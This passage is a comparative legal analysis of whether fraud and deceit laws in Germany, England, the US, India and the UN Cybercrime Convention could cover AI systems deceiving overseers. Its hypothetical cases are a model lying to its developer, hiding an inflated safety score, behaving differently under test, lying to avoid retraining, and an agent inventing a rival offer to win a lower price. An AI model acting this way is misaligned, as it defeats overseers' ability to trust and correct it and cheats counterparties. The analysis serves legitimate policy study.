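An error is a false belief about the fact in question. The deceiver can cause or maintain it, but merely exploiting an existing error is not enough unless the deceiver has a duty to correct it. The Beijing red line leaves open whether a system that says nothing can "cause" a misunderstanding, but this rule settles the question for German criminal law.

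On the prevailing view, a victim who doubts a statement is still in error if she considers it possibly true, because requiring full conviction would leave her assets with too little protection. This rule suits overseers, who are supposed to doubt a model's statements. A developer who thought a model's denial was only probably true, and approved the release anyway, would still be in error.

An unspoken assumption can count as an error, but complete ignorance does not. The standard example is a train conductor who asks whether anyone has just boarded. If nobody answers, he assumes that everything is in order, and that belief is enough for an error. If he walks past without asking because he takes it for granted that everyone has a ticket, he makes no error. A regulator who asks whether a model behaves differently under test is therefore in a better position to show an error than one who never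 raises the subject.

Courts also consider whether the point mattered to the victim. A shop that accepts a credit card is not mistaken about the customer's ability to pay if the card company guarantees payment. In Germany's simplified procedure for collecting debts, the court official does not check whether the claim is justified, so a false claim generally produces no error, although one appeal court has held otherwise for claims that the official could see were baseless. By the same reasoning, an authority that filed a developer's test report without evaluating it might have no belief about whether the report was true.

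German fraud law treats only human beings as capable of error. A driver who fills up at a self-service petrol station without meaning to pay, and who wrongly expects the staff to notice him, has deceived nobody and can be guilty only of attempted fraud. The rule also excludes cases in which one AI system misleads another and no person sees the false information.

### From the decision to the loss

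Fraud under section 263 requires a disposition, although the text of the section does not mention one. *Strukturkarten*, Peters's chart for law students in Munich, marks it as an unwritten element. A disposition is any act, toleration or omission by the deceived person that directly reduces somebody's assets. This requirement separates fraud, in which victims harm themselves, from theft, in which the offender takes something. On the prevailing view, a shopper who hides a CD under a brochure in his trolley commits theft, because the cashier cannot dispose of something she does not know is there.

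The deceived person need not be the one who loses money. A bank clerk, for example, can dispose of the bank's assets. But the deceived person must have a connection to the person who bears the loss, such as legal authority over their property or at least some responsibility for it. The effect on the assets must also be direct. If a lie only gives the deceiver an opportunity to cause the loss by committing a further offence, there is no disposition.

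To find the loss, a court compares the total value of the victim's assets immediately before and after the disposition. Anything the victim receives directly through the same disposition counts in the calculation. In the hypothetical case involving money, the seller believes the AI agent's invented rival offer and agrees to sell for $90,000, which is the disposition. The calculation is then:

loss = market value of the goods − price received

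The seller loses $10,000 if the goods are worth $100,000, and $5,000 if they are worth $95,000. If they are worth $90,000, she has received their full value and lost nothing, even if the company would have paid $100,000 without the lie.

The list price does not establish a loss, since a seller can ask for more than the goods are worth. The extra $10,000 is then only a hoped-for profit, and section 263 protects what people already have. Hefendehl gives the example of a shopper who falsely tells another that a bargain has sold out so that he can buy the last one himself. The other shopper pays more elsewhere but suffers no loss in the legal sense. The result might differ if the seller had given up a secure right to the higher price, for instance because another customer was already bound to pay it.

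A BGH ruling of March 2013 complicated the calculation by holding that, in a market economy, the parties to a contract set the value of the goods by agreeing on a price. If that applied without exception, the goods would be worth $90,000 because the seller had agreed to that price, and a successful lie about price could never cause a loss. The court limited the idea to negotiations free of such deception, and later rulings returned to objective values as the general rule. Hefendehl defends the agreed price as a starting point but also makes an exception for deception about value.

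The seller's right to cancel the contract does not remove the loss. Courts leave this right out of the calculation because deceived people usually do not know they have it, and using it would mean risking a lawsuit.

The offender must also act intentionally and aim at an unlawful gain that corresponds to the victim's loss. Here the two match, because the company saves the $10,000 that the seller loses. Someone who told the seller the same lie out of spite, without wanting anyone to profit, would not commit fraud. But German criminal law punishes only human beings, and no human told the agent to lie. A prosecutor would have to find a person at the company who knew that the agent invented offers and used it to save money. Without such a person there is no crime, however large the seller's loss.

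### The Constitutional Court's demand for a figure

The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) has made it harder to prove a loss. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows punishment only if a law had already defined the crime when the act was committed, and courts may not extend an offence beyond its wording. In 2010 the court applied this principle to breach of trust (section 266), the offence of misusing power over somebody else's assets. The case concerned board members of a Berlin mortgage bank who had approved just under 20 million marks in poorly secured loans for prefabricated flats.

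According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against convictions for abuse of trust partially successful* (2010), criminal courts may treat the risk of a future loss as a present loss, but they must establish that loss by recognised valuation methods, with an expert if the analysis is complex. The criminal courts had not done this for the Berlin loans, so the Constitutional Court overturned the board members' convictions.

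The BVerfG's *2 BvR 2500/09, 2 BvR 1857/10* (2011) applied the same requirement to fraud. Three men planned to raise money for al-Qaeda by insuring the life of one of them, faking his death in Egypt and claiming the payout. He applied for 28 policies and obtained nine, which guaranteed a total of €1,264,092 on his death. The police arrested the men before they could go further. The BGH nonetheless found them guilty of completed fraud in the nine cases, reasoning that the insurers had already suffered a loss by signing contracts with a customer who meant to cheat them.

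The Constitutional Court accepted that the men had deceived the insurers and that merely signing a contract can cause a loss. It still overturned the judgment, because nobody had calculated the loss or reliably estimated how likely the plan was to succeed. The men had yet to obtain the false papers, and the police had been monitoring them closely. A possible loss is not enough. Except in simple and clear cases, a criminal court must state the amount of the loss and explain it in economic terms. If an exact figure is impossible, the court may estimate a minimum. The Federal Constitutional Court's English summary of the decision, *On the permissibility of admitting personal information in criminal proceedings* (2011), criticises the BGH for relying on abstract risks that exist in any contract with a dishonest partner.

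### The three cases without a financial loss

None of the other three test cases is fraud under section 263, even if a court attributes the model's conduct and knowledge to a person.

The false answer comes closest to fraud, because the model expressly lies about a past event and the developer believes it. But approving a release is not a disposition, because it does not directly reduce anyone's assets and may well bring in money. If the released model later causes an accident and the developer has to pay compensation, the loss results from those later events. A prosecutor could argue that the approval had already burdened the developer with a risk of claims, but after the life insurance case would have to put a figure on that risk.

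The silence case fails at the first link. The developer wrongly believes that the safety score is right, but the model did not create that belief and has no legal duty to correct it. An engineer who noticed the error might have such a duty under a contract or a statute. Even that duty might not be enough because, according to Hefendehl, it must exist specifically to protect the other party's assets. A duty to protect the public from dangerous models has a different purpose. If a court accepted the duty anyway, the case would fail at the disposition for the same reason as the false-answer case.

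Peters distinguishes merely changing facts from influencing somebody's beliefs through communication, so a model that changes its conduct during a test may not be deceiving anyone. Its good behaviour during the test is real, and the regulator observes nothing false. The only possible deception is an implied statement that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. The betting case supports finding such a statement when a developer submits a model for a licence, but a developer who does not know about the changed behaviour has no intent to deceive. A fraud charge would also fail the disposition requirement, because granting a licence does not reduce the state's assets and the regulator is not disposing of the assets of people whom the model might harm.

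### Offences and rules that leave out an element

German legislators have repeatedly created separate rules for cases that an element of section 263 would exclude. The clearest example is computer fraud under section 263a. Somebody who enters false data into an automated payment system deceives no human being, and a machine cannot hold a mistaken belief. Section 263a therefore replaces error and disposition with a requirement that the offender influence the result of data processing, for example by configuring a program incorrectly or using incomplete data. The offence still requires a financial loss and the aim of an unlawful gain. English law, by contrast, recognises that a person can make a false statement to a machine.

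Developers use automated monitors to check their AI models. If a model misled only such a monitor, section 263 would not apply, because no person would have believed anything false. Section 263a could in principle apply, but only if the manipulation caused a financial loss. A treaty that copied section 263 but not section 263a would fail to cover the deception of automated systems, a gap that German law closed long ago for payment systems.

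Forgery law comes closer to the false-answer case. Section 268 punishes anyone who falsifies a technical record to deceive others in legal dealings. A technical record is one that a device produces at least partly automatically and that serves to prove a legally relevant fact. Interfering with the recording process also counts. The offence does not require a financial loss. A person who tampered with the automatic log of a safety test before submitting it to a regulator could commit this offence. But the offence would cover only the tampering or the use of the falsified log, not a later false answer about the log.

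Subsidy fraud under section 264 does not require a financial loss. The BGH's *5 StR 228/23* (30 January 2024) concerned a federal programme that paid half the cost of innovation advice for small and medium-sized companies. The companies had to pay the other half to show that they were serious about their projects. A consultancy first gave its clients their half and later disguised the payments as fees for sham orders, while confirming to the authorities that the clients had paid their share. It received about €3.9 million for some 340 consultations between 2011 and 2015.

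The defendants argued that they should have received lower sentences, because they had provided the advice in full and the real loss was only a fraction of the subsidies. The BGH rejected their appeals. Section 264 punishes the deception alone, even if it has no consequences, although a court may consider the amount of money when sentencing.

But the offence applies only to subsidies, meaning benefits from public funds that the recipient gets at least partly without giving a market return. Subsidies under German law must also go to a business and aim to promote the economy, but EU subsidies need not. False or incomplete information must concern facts that a law, or the authority acting under a law, has designated as relevant, or facts on which the subsidy legally depends. In the consultancy case, the programme's guidelines had designated the client's own contribution as relevant, and the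 forms mentioned it in bold type. Section 264 also punishes withholding relevant facts in breach of the rules on subsidies. Recklessness is enough for both giving false information and withholding facts, but the maximum penalty is then lower, at three years.

Subsidy fraud does not cover applications for a licence to release an AI model, but an offence with the same structure could. The authority would designate in advance which test results mattered, and the prosecution would have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave false information about them. In the changed-conduct case, a developer who had no reason to suspect the model would still not be guilty.

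German law already has similar offences for false or incomplete information in share prospectuses (section 264a) and applications for business loans (section 265b). Neither requires an actual loss. A developer that deliberately left a failed safety test out of a share prospectus could therefore commit a crime even if the shares kept their value, provided that the result was relevant to investors' decisions.

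Private law does not require a loss either. Section 123 of the Civil Code, the German counterpart of French dol, allows a person to cancel a contract if fraudulent deception led them to agree to it. The deception must be intentional, but it need not aim at a gain. In the money case, if the goods were worth exactly $90,000, the agent's lie would not be a crime, but the seller could still cancel the sale, provided that the law attributed the lie to the company.

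Silence counts as deception under section 123 only if the silent party had a duty to disclose, as in Chinese law. If a third party committed the deception, the victim can cancel the contract only if the other contracting party knew or should have known about it. So even if a court treated a company's AI agent as a third party, the victim could cancel if the company should have known that the agent invented offers.

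A regulator would have to rely on administrative law instead, as in France. Under section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may withdraw an unlawful licence. A holder who obtained it through materially incorrect or incomplete information cannot claim compensation for relying on it, even if nobody meant to mislead the authority. Section 48 is the most useful German rule for the changed-conduct case, provided the licence was unlawful, for example because the model never met the legal safety requirements.

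Austrian criminal law goes further. Section 108 of the Criminal Code punishes a person who purposely harms somebody's rights by deceiving that person, or a third party, about facts and so leading them to do, tolerate or omit something. The harm need not be financial, which would suit a ban on deceiving overseers. But the section excludes sovereign rights, meaning the powers of the state, so a regulator could not rely on it merely because a deception had distorted its decision on a licence. In the false-answer case, a prosecutor would have to name a right of the developer that the lie had harmed and show that the deceiver's purpose was to harm it.

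### Whether the loss element keeps fraud narrow and provable

Section 263 applies to all dealings between people, from a supermarket purchase to a company takeover. Without the loss element, a buyer who falsely claimed to have a better offer while haggling could face prosecution even if the seller received a fair price. The Constitutional Court emphasised that this element prevents prosecutors from punishing "general dishonesty" or bad intentions alone. Cancelling the contract under section 123 is a more proportionate response to a lie that caused no financial loss.

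The claim that the loss makes fraud easier to prove is much weaker. In the life insurance case, the police had secretly recorded conversations about the plan, and the Constitutional Court did not object to the finding of deception. It overturned the conviction because of the finding of loss, and the BGH itself had admitted that there were no recognised benchmarks for assessing that loss.

Loans cause similar difficulties. According to HRRS, an online journal of criminal case law, the BGH requires criminal courts to value the loss as of the moment the bank pays out the money and, as a rule, to put a figure on it. In another case in HRRS, a trial court had simply subtracted the property's price from the loan amount. The BGH rejected this method because the loss is the additional risk the bank took on as a result of the deception.

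Calculating the additional risk would be harder still for an AI model. Suppose that a false test result led a developer to release a model, and that the release raised the probability of a €1 billion accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would rise from €10,000 to €100,000, so the deception would have caused a calculated loss of €90,000. But a court would need defensible estimates of both probabilities, and there may be no statistics for a new kind of accident. Without such estimates, the court would have to treat the danger as a mere possibility of loss, however severe the accident might be, and the loss element would exclude the cases that worry AI researchers most.

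Subsidy fraud is a narrow offence even though it requires no loss. It covers only a particular procedure and the facts designated as relevant, and a court can establish both from documents. That approach would not work for section 263, which covers all kinds of transactions, but it could work for a ban that protected only the overseers of AI systems.

Germany would still have to define such an offence precisely to satisfy Article 103(2). In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld the vaguely worded offence of breach of trust, partly because years of case law had clarified its meaning. A new offence of deceiving AI overseers would have no case law at first. If a treaty used a phrase as open as "consistently cause", the German legislature would have to make it precise before a criminal court could apply the ban.

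## Common-law fraud in England, the United States and India

Common-law countries define fraud differently. Judges developed the civil wrong of deceit, which requires a false statement, a guilty state of mind, a victim who relied on the statement and a loss. Legislatures later created crimes that don't require all of these elements. In England and the United States, a lie can now be a crime even if nobody lost anything, but only if the liar was trying to get money or property. Indian law also covers some lies that harm a person's body, mind or reputation, so it is the closest of the three to a ban on AI systems deceiving their overseers.

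### The elements of deceit

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company had borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand its trade, when they really needed it to pay pressing debts. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Cotton said a lender had to prove that the statements were untrue, that the directors knew this or were careless whether they were true, that they intended people to act on them, and that the lender did so and lost money.

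The directors had lied about their own intentions, and the court treated those intentions as a matter of fact, as German courts do. The lender had also misunderstood what security he would get for his loan, but he still won because a lie need only be one of the reasons for the victim's decision.

Four years later, in *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords explained what "careless" meant. A tramway company's prospectus claimed the right to use steam power, although this required the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors had taken that consent for granted, and the Board refused it. The judges held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly (without caring whether it is true). Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. Lord Herschell emphasised that nothing short of fraud would support a claim in deceit.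 The directors had honestly believed what they wrote, so they were not liable.

A lack of reasonable grounds can be evidence of fraud but is not itself fraud. A developer who assures a regulator that a model is safe commits deceit if they sign the assurance without caring what the test results show, but not if they sincerely believe it, however foolishly.

The victim must also have relied on the statement. The High Court set out the current rules in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), a case brought by the Danish tax authority (SKAT). A court asks what the victim would have done if the defendant had said nothing, not what she would have done if she had known the truth. If an engineer has already decided to release a model and questions it only to complete the file, she does not rely on its false answer, because she would have released the model even if it had said nothing.

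If a false statement was likely to make somebody act as the victim did, English courts presume that it had that effect, and the presumption is very hard to rebut if the statement was fraudulent. The victim's carelessness is no defence, and a victim who suspected the lie may still win. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court allowed an insurer to undo a settlement with an injured worker who had exaggerated his injuries, although the insurer had suspected the exaggeration when it agreed to pay. Like German law, English law can therefore protect an overseer who acts on a model's answer despite doubting it.

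### Silence, half-truths and concealment

Silence alone is usually not deceit. English law generally expects each party to a bargain to discover the facts for itself, even if one party knows that the other is mistaken. Deliberate silence that would be dol in France can therefore be lawful in England.

The position changes once somebody makes a misleadingly incomplete statement. A developer who tells a regulator that a model passed nine tests, but leaves out a tenth that it failed, has told a half-truth. A true statement can also become false before the other party acts on it. In a 1936 case, a doctor selling his practice correctly stated its income in January, then fell ill and lost most of his patients before the sale in May. The court held that he should have told the buyers. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to correct a safety report if a later test contradicts it before the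 regulator decides.

A duty to speak can also come from a statute or from a relationship of trust, such as between trustee and beneficiary, but not from an ordinary commercial relationship.

Hiding a defect is different from keeping quiet about it. In an 1813 case, a seller kept a ship afloat so that buyers could not see its rotten hull. In a 1980s case, a landlord's contractor covered up dry rot in a flat before a sale. Both cases led to liability for deceit, although the deception was mainly by conduct.

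The closest parallel to a model that behaves better during tests is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. When English car owners sued for deceit, Volkswagen argued that the owners had never thought about whether the cars were cheating, so they could not have relied on any implied statement about it. In 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage.

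Another judge had reached a stricter result the same year in a case brought by Leeds City Council. The council said Barclays had implied that it was not manipulating interest rates, but lost because it had never considered the possibility that Barclays was. German criminal law makes a similar distinction.

In the SKAT case, Mr Justice Andrew Baker thought that judges had overcomplicated the question of whether someone can rely on an implied statement without thinking about it. A diner who orders a meal implies that he will pay for it. The waiter probably gives this no thought, but would not serve a diner who said he did not intend to pay. The judge thought this was enough to find reliance. If other courts agree, a regulator who never imagined that a model might recognise its tests could still have relied on the model's behaviour in those tests being typical.

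### England's Fraud Act

The *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, moved the focus from the effect on the victim to the offender's conduct and intent. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain, cause a loss or expose somebody to a risk of loss. It is fraud even if nobody believes the statement, acts on it or loses anything. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

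A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. It can concern facts, law or somebody's state of mind, and it can be implied. Dishonesty is a separate requirement. To test for it, courts establish what the defendant actually knew or believed, then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest.

Section 2 also covers statements submitted to a "system or device", with or without human intervention. A false test report can therefore be a representation even if only an automated monitor processes it, so no separate offence like German computer fraud is needed. Under section 3, failing to disclose information counts only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. Section 4 covers people who abuse a position in which they are expected to protect somebody's financial interests, and the abuse can consist of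 an omission.

All three forms of the offence use the definitions of gain and loss in section 5, which cover only "money or other property". The definitions are otherwise broad. A gain includes keeping what one already has, and a loss includes not getting what one might have got. German courts do not usually count missing out on a hoped-for profit as a loss.

The Act also makes it an offence to make or supply an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes any program or electronic data. A company that sold a purchasing agent, knowing that somebody had adapted it to invent rival offers, could commit this offence before the agent had misled anyone. The prosecution would have to prove what the supplier knew or intended, and showing that the agent lied would not be enough.

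### American fraud law and the property requirement

Federal wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through lies, using interstate communications such as phone calls or emails. The US Supreme Court recently rejected one possible limit on the offence and kept another.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned a contractor that did painting work for Pennsylvania's transport department. The contractor had promised to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed on orders and invoices for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, so the contractor argued that the department had received what it paid for.

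The court upheld the convictions 9–0. It held that a person who uses a materially false claim to draw someone into a transaction can be guilty of fraud without seeking to cause economic loss, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kousisis v. United States*. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury as the victims spending their money in reliance on lies.

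In Kousisis, the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that fraud at common law had always required economic loss. It also pointed to two of its earlier decisions. According to SCOTUSblog, one involved a scheme that deprived a newspaper of the exclusive use of its confidential information, and the other involved a fraudster who targeted a bank but did not cost it any money. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in Kousisis but worried that the majority's reasoning would turn harmless lies into federal crimes.

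A lie told during a transaction is wire fraud in the United States only if it is material. Materiality depends on "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient", according to a ruling quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025). A failed deception can still be a crime, because the wire fraud statute punishes the scheme and section 2 of the English Act punishes the false statement, whether or not anyone is deceived.

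The other limit is that the scheme must aim to obtain money or property. Ciminelli v. United States (2023) concerned a building contractor accused of rigging the bidding for state-funded projects. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the victim of information it needed to control its assets. Bloomberg Tax's *Justices Uphold PennDOT Contractor's Wire Fraud Convictions* (2025) explains that the court rejected this theory because information needed for economic decisions is not a traditional form of property.

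Ciminelli is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use wire fraud as a model for protecting overseers. An AI system that misleads its developer takes away the information the developer needs for a good decision, which is exactly what Ciminelli held that wire fraud does not protect. Regulators are no better protected. In Cleveland v. United States (2000), the applicants had lied to obtain Louisiana licences for video-poker machines, and the court held that a licence is not property while the state still holds it. In Kousisis the court repeated that wire fraud does not cover schemes aimed at the government's regulatory power.

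Another federal offence, section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, fills part of this gap. A person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or hides a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The offence requires neither a financial aim nor a victim who believed the lie. It would be a better starting point for a treaty than wire fraud, but it protects the government and would not cover a lie that stayed inside a private company.

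### Cheating in Indian law

India's main fraud offence is cheating, under section 318 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the colonial Penal Code in July 2024. The definition has changed little since 1860 and has two branches. Under the first, the offender deceives someone and thereby fraudulently or dishonestly induces them to hand over property or let someone keep it. Under the second, the offender intentionally induces the deceived person to act or fail to act in a way they otherwise would not have, and the act or omission causes or is likely to cause them harm "in body, mind, reputation or property".

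The second branch does not require a financial motive. The Indian Supreme Court confirmed in 2000 that the inducement under this branch must be intentional but need not be fraudulent or dishonest. Likely harm is enough, so a prosecutor could act before an accident. But the harm must threaten the deceived person. A lie that led a regulator to license a model dangerous only to the public might fall outside the definition.

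Section 318 also treats a dishonest concealment of facts as deception, but the code defines "dishonestly" as intending a wrongful gain or loss of property. A person who hides a failed test to win a payment therefore deceives, while a person who hides it to protect a colleague's reputation may not. This appears to make Indian law less strict about silence than French law. Some lies count as deception even without a financial motive.

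Indian courts have also defined property broadly. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction for attempted cheating of a man who had falsely claimed to be a graduate and a teacher so that Patna University would let him sit a master's examination. The university sent him an admission card but discovered the lie before he could use it. The court treated the card as property because of its value to him, though it would not have sold for much. Under Indian law, but not United States law, an AI developer who lied to obtain a licence might therefore be deceiving the regulator into handing over property.

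### A tax authority that nobody deceived

The SKAT case shows how much the reliance requirement can matter when a victim processes claims routinely. Danish companies withhold 27 per cent of each dividend and pay it to SKAT, the tax authority. Some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, owe no Danish tax under treaties and can claim the money back. Sanjay Shah, a British financier, and others arranged trades around dividend dates without any real shares changing hands. Their clients then claimed refunds of tax that nobody had withheld from their payments.

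Between mid-2012 and mid-2015, SKAT paid 4,170 of these claims, worth just under 12.1 billion kroner, or about £1.4 billion. It sued in London for deceit and related wrongs, and the trial dealt with 56 defendants, according to the High Court's press summary. SKAT lost, although the judge found that none of the refund claims was valid. He also did not believe that Shah had thought they were, and he found that Shah had been dishonest in various ways.

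One reason was that hardly anybody had told SKAT anything false. Applicants did not have to confirm on its form that they had owned shares or were entitled to a refund. SKAT argued that they implied both by making a claim. The judge disagreed, because asking for money is not the same as stating that the conditions for receiving it are met. At most, some covering letters implied that a company had withheld tax from the payment in question, but nobody at SKAT paid attention to those letters.

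The other reason was reliance. One clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90 per cent of the claims, and by 2015 he was handling about 70 to 80 a day. He checked that the paperwork was complete, the figures matched and the claimant had the right tax status abroad, but his job did not include checking whether the claimant had ever owned the shares.

Much of the checking was manual, but so mechanical that software could have done it, though *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, describes the system as largely automated. The judge held that the same test applies whether checking is manual or automated. He also held that an organisation can rely on a statement through the design of its system, even if no human considers the statement when it arrives, and called this systemic reliance.

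His example is an online form with a box that applicants tick to say "I owned these shares". The designers wanted that assurance before paying, so the software rejects every application without a tick. The designers have then relied in advance on what future applicants will say, and each automatic payment completes that reliance. An English court had already accepted reliance by a computer in a 2007 case about people who ordered Renault cars with a fleet discount they knew they were not entitled to.

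SKAT could not show that anyone had designed its system in this way. It called no witness who could explain the design, and its own records suggested otherwise. In 2006 a French company had claimed more than half of the tax due on a dividend from the telecoms company TDC, although TDC's website showed that another shareholder owned 88.2 per cent of the shares. Officials discussed the need for information about the underlying trades, and SKAT obtained more documents before eventually paying. It later simplified the form, dropping a requirement for the company to certify that it had deducted the tax.

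In February 2012, just before the disputed trades began, an official wrote that he dared not estimate how much SKAT was losing on unjustified refunds. By 2015 the disputed refund claims on Carlsberg's dividend equalled 75 per cent of all the tax on that dividend. The judge concluded that SKAT knew its paperwork did not establish entitlement to a refund and paid anyway. Its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and the traders had exploited them without deceiving anyone.

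Other courts reached different results. A New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against some of the participants, and courts in Dubai also found in its favour. In December 2024 a Danish criminal court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison over 3,399 claims worth about 9 billion kroner. Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026) reports that the court considered the documents to be based on fiction because Shah's companies had not owned the shares. The English judge treated these decisions as irrelevant because the legal claims and the evidence might have been different.

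Appeals in both countries may end the disagreement. Shah's criminal appeal began in Copenhagen in November 2026, and his lawyer is relying on the English judgment, according to B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026). The English Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal from 9 to 16 March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (August 2026).

### What overseers who use automated monitors can learn

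A monitor that only checks whether a developer has filed a complete safety report would put a regulator in SKAT's position. The regulator could improve its case by requiring an express statement, such as "no system has altered these results", and programming the monitor to reject any report without it. It should also record why it requires the statement. If the regulator later discovers that the monitor regularly approves unsafe models, it should fix or replace the monitor, because a court might otherwise conclude that the regulator had accepted the risk.

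Systemic reliance is harder to show if the monitor is itself an AI model, because nobody wrote a rule connecting a particular statement to an approval, and the designers may be unable to explain why the monitor approved a report. Dechert warns that such opacity could defeat a fraud claim. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority* also describes a tension between automated processing and legal rules that assume communication between people.

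Unlike a clerk, an AI monitor can be run again to test whether a false statement affected its decision. If it approved a report in 95 of 100 runs with the statement but only 20 of 100 without it, that would be good evidence that the statement made a difference. It would not prove that the designers intended the monitor to depend on the statement, and that intention was central to the judge's account of systemic reliance. An appeal court could decide that the effect on the outcome is enough.

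A criminal offence modelled on section 2 of the Fraud Act would avoid the problem of reliance, because the offence is complete when somebody submits the false statement. It would not have solved SKAT's other problem, which was that its form required applicants to state almost nothing. A treaty that dropped the reliance requirement would still need regulators to ask clear questions.

### The four cases under common-law rules

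The results below assume that a court attributes the model's conduct and knowledge to a person and, when the developer is the victim, treats that person as separate from the developer.

| Case | Deceit | Fraud Act 2006 | US wire fraud | Indian cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | No loss so far | Only with a financial aim | Approval is not property | Probably |
| Silence | No statement | No legal duty to disclose | No lie and no property | Only with a financial aim |
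| Changed conduct | No loss to the regulator | Possible if the developer knew | A licence is not the state's property | Uncertain |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The false answer satisfies the difficult parts of deceit, and the developer will also suffer a loss if the release later forces it to pay compensation. Under the Fraud Act, liability depends on why the model lied. If its written reasoning shows that it lied to earn revenue from the release, it intended a gain of money, but if it lied to avoid retraining, it intended no gain or loss of money. It seems odd for a safety rule to depend on that difference.

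Indian law avoids this outcome because the lie intentionally led the developer to do something likely to damage its reputation or property. In the United States, wire fraud could apply if someone at the company knew the result was false and used it to sell access to the model. After Kousisis, it would not matter that customers received a service worth what they paid.

In the silence case, the model has made no statement that the omission could turn into a half-truth, and no law requires it to disclose the error. The result in England could change if the model itself wrote the safety report and included the inflated score. Reporting a score without mentioning a known error in it would be misleading, so section 2 could apply instead of section 3 if there was a financial aim. A treaty could also create a duty to disclose known errors, but section 3 would still require a financial aim.

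In the changed-conduct case, a developer who applied for a licence knowing about the model's behaviour would be making an implied false statement, much as in German law. The regulator loses no money, so it has no claim in deceit. The Fraud Act could apply if the developer wanted the licence in order to sell the model, although a court might ask whether income from future sales was too remote from the false statement. In the United States, the wire fraud statute would not protect the regulator, but section 1001 could apply if the regulator were a federal agency. An Indian prosecutor could argue that the licence is property, like the examination card. None of these offences would cover a developer who did not know about the changed behaviour, unless a court treated the model's knowledge as the developer's own.

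Inventing the rival offer is deceit even if the goods were worth only the $90,000 the seller received. English courts can compensate a victim who would have got better terms from the same party without the lie, so the seller could recover the other $10,000 if she proved that the company would have paid it. In 1952 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a similar claim by a tenant who agreed to a higher rent because his landlord invented a competing offer. Under the Fraud Act, the $10,000 counts as a gain to the company, which keeps it, and a loss to the seller, who might have got it.

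A prosecution in the United States would be less certain to succeed. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that deception about a party's negotiating position is not wire fraud, because bluffing is a normal part of bargaining. An invented offer goes further than a bluff about what the buyer will pay, because it is a false claim about what someone else has done.

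## How existing treaties and model contract rules define fraud

Countries with very different fraud laws have already agreed on wording about deception. Article 13 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, requires each party to punish fraud committed through computers. France, Germany, Britain, India and China have signed the convention. Article 13 is the closest existing treaty text to a ready-made clause for a ban on AI deception, but it applies only if the deception causes someone to lose property.

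### The three routes of Article 13

Article 13 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) makes it a crime to cause another person "a loss of property" in any of three ways: (a) tampering with electronic data, for example by changing the account number on a stored invoice; (b) interfering with a computer system, for example by making a cash machine pay out too much; or (c) deceiving a person through a computer system. In every case the offender must act intentionally, "without right" and with the "fraudulent or dishonest intent" of gaining money or other property.

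Routes (a) and (b) don't require anyone to be deceived, and they cover much the same ground as Germany's separate offence of computer fraud. Route (c) does require a deceived person and resembles section 263, the ordinary German fraud offence. If a false safety report misled only an automated monitor, a prosecutor would therefore have to use route (a).

Route (c) covers "any deception as to factual circumstances". The convention doesn't define "deception" or "factual circumstances", so it leaves open whether a prediction that a model will be safe is covered. It defines a computer system to include any device that processes data automatically under a program, so a model's typed answer counts as a statement made through a computer system.

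The deception must also cause a person to do or omit something "which that person would not otherwise do or omit to do". This is wider than the German requirement of a disposition, because the act or omission itself need not reduce anyone's assets. As in German law, the person deceived need not be the person who loses property.

The word "otherwise" in Article 13 is ambiguous. English courts ask what the victim would have done if the deceiver had said nothing, but a court could instead ask what she would have done if she had known the truth.

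Finally, somebody must lose property and the offender must have aimed at a gain. Route (c) therefore contains all five usual elements of fraud, but it does not mention silence.

### How the deception clause changed during the negotiations

The United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document on the general provisions and the provisions on criminalization* (2022), an early draft of its cybercrime convention, listed three methods of fraud: false representation, failing to disclose information and abuse of position. England's Fraud Act has the same three forms. But the draft didn't specify when a person had to disclose information, while the English offence applies only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it.

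The draft's deception clause was also broader than the final one. It covered using a computer system to "deceive or induce" someone, which might have included persuasion without a lie. It applied whether the offender sought an economic benefit or data.

The United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023), issued by the committee's chair in May, no longer included the deception clause or the list of methods. It kept only tampering with data and interfering with a system.

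That summer, governments proposed amendments that would bring deception back, recorded as of 31 August in an annotated version of the United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023). The European Union and 34 other delegations, including the United States, China, India and Britain, supported a clause almost identical to today's route (c). Russia and Venezuela preferred a clause covering any use of a computer system to deceive somebody or abuse their confidence in order to make them act. Their version did not require that the person would otherwise have acted differently. None of the amendments to the fraud article restored the words on failing to disclose information.

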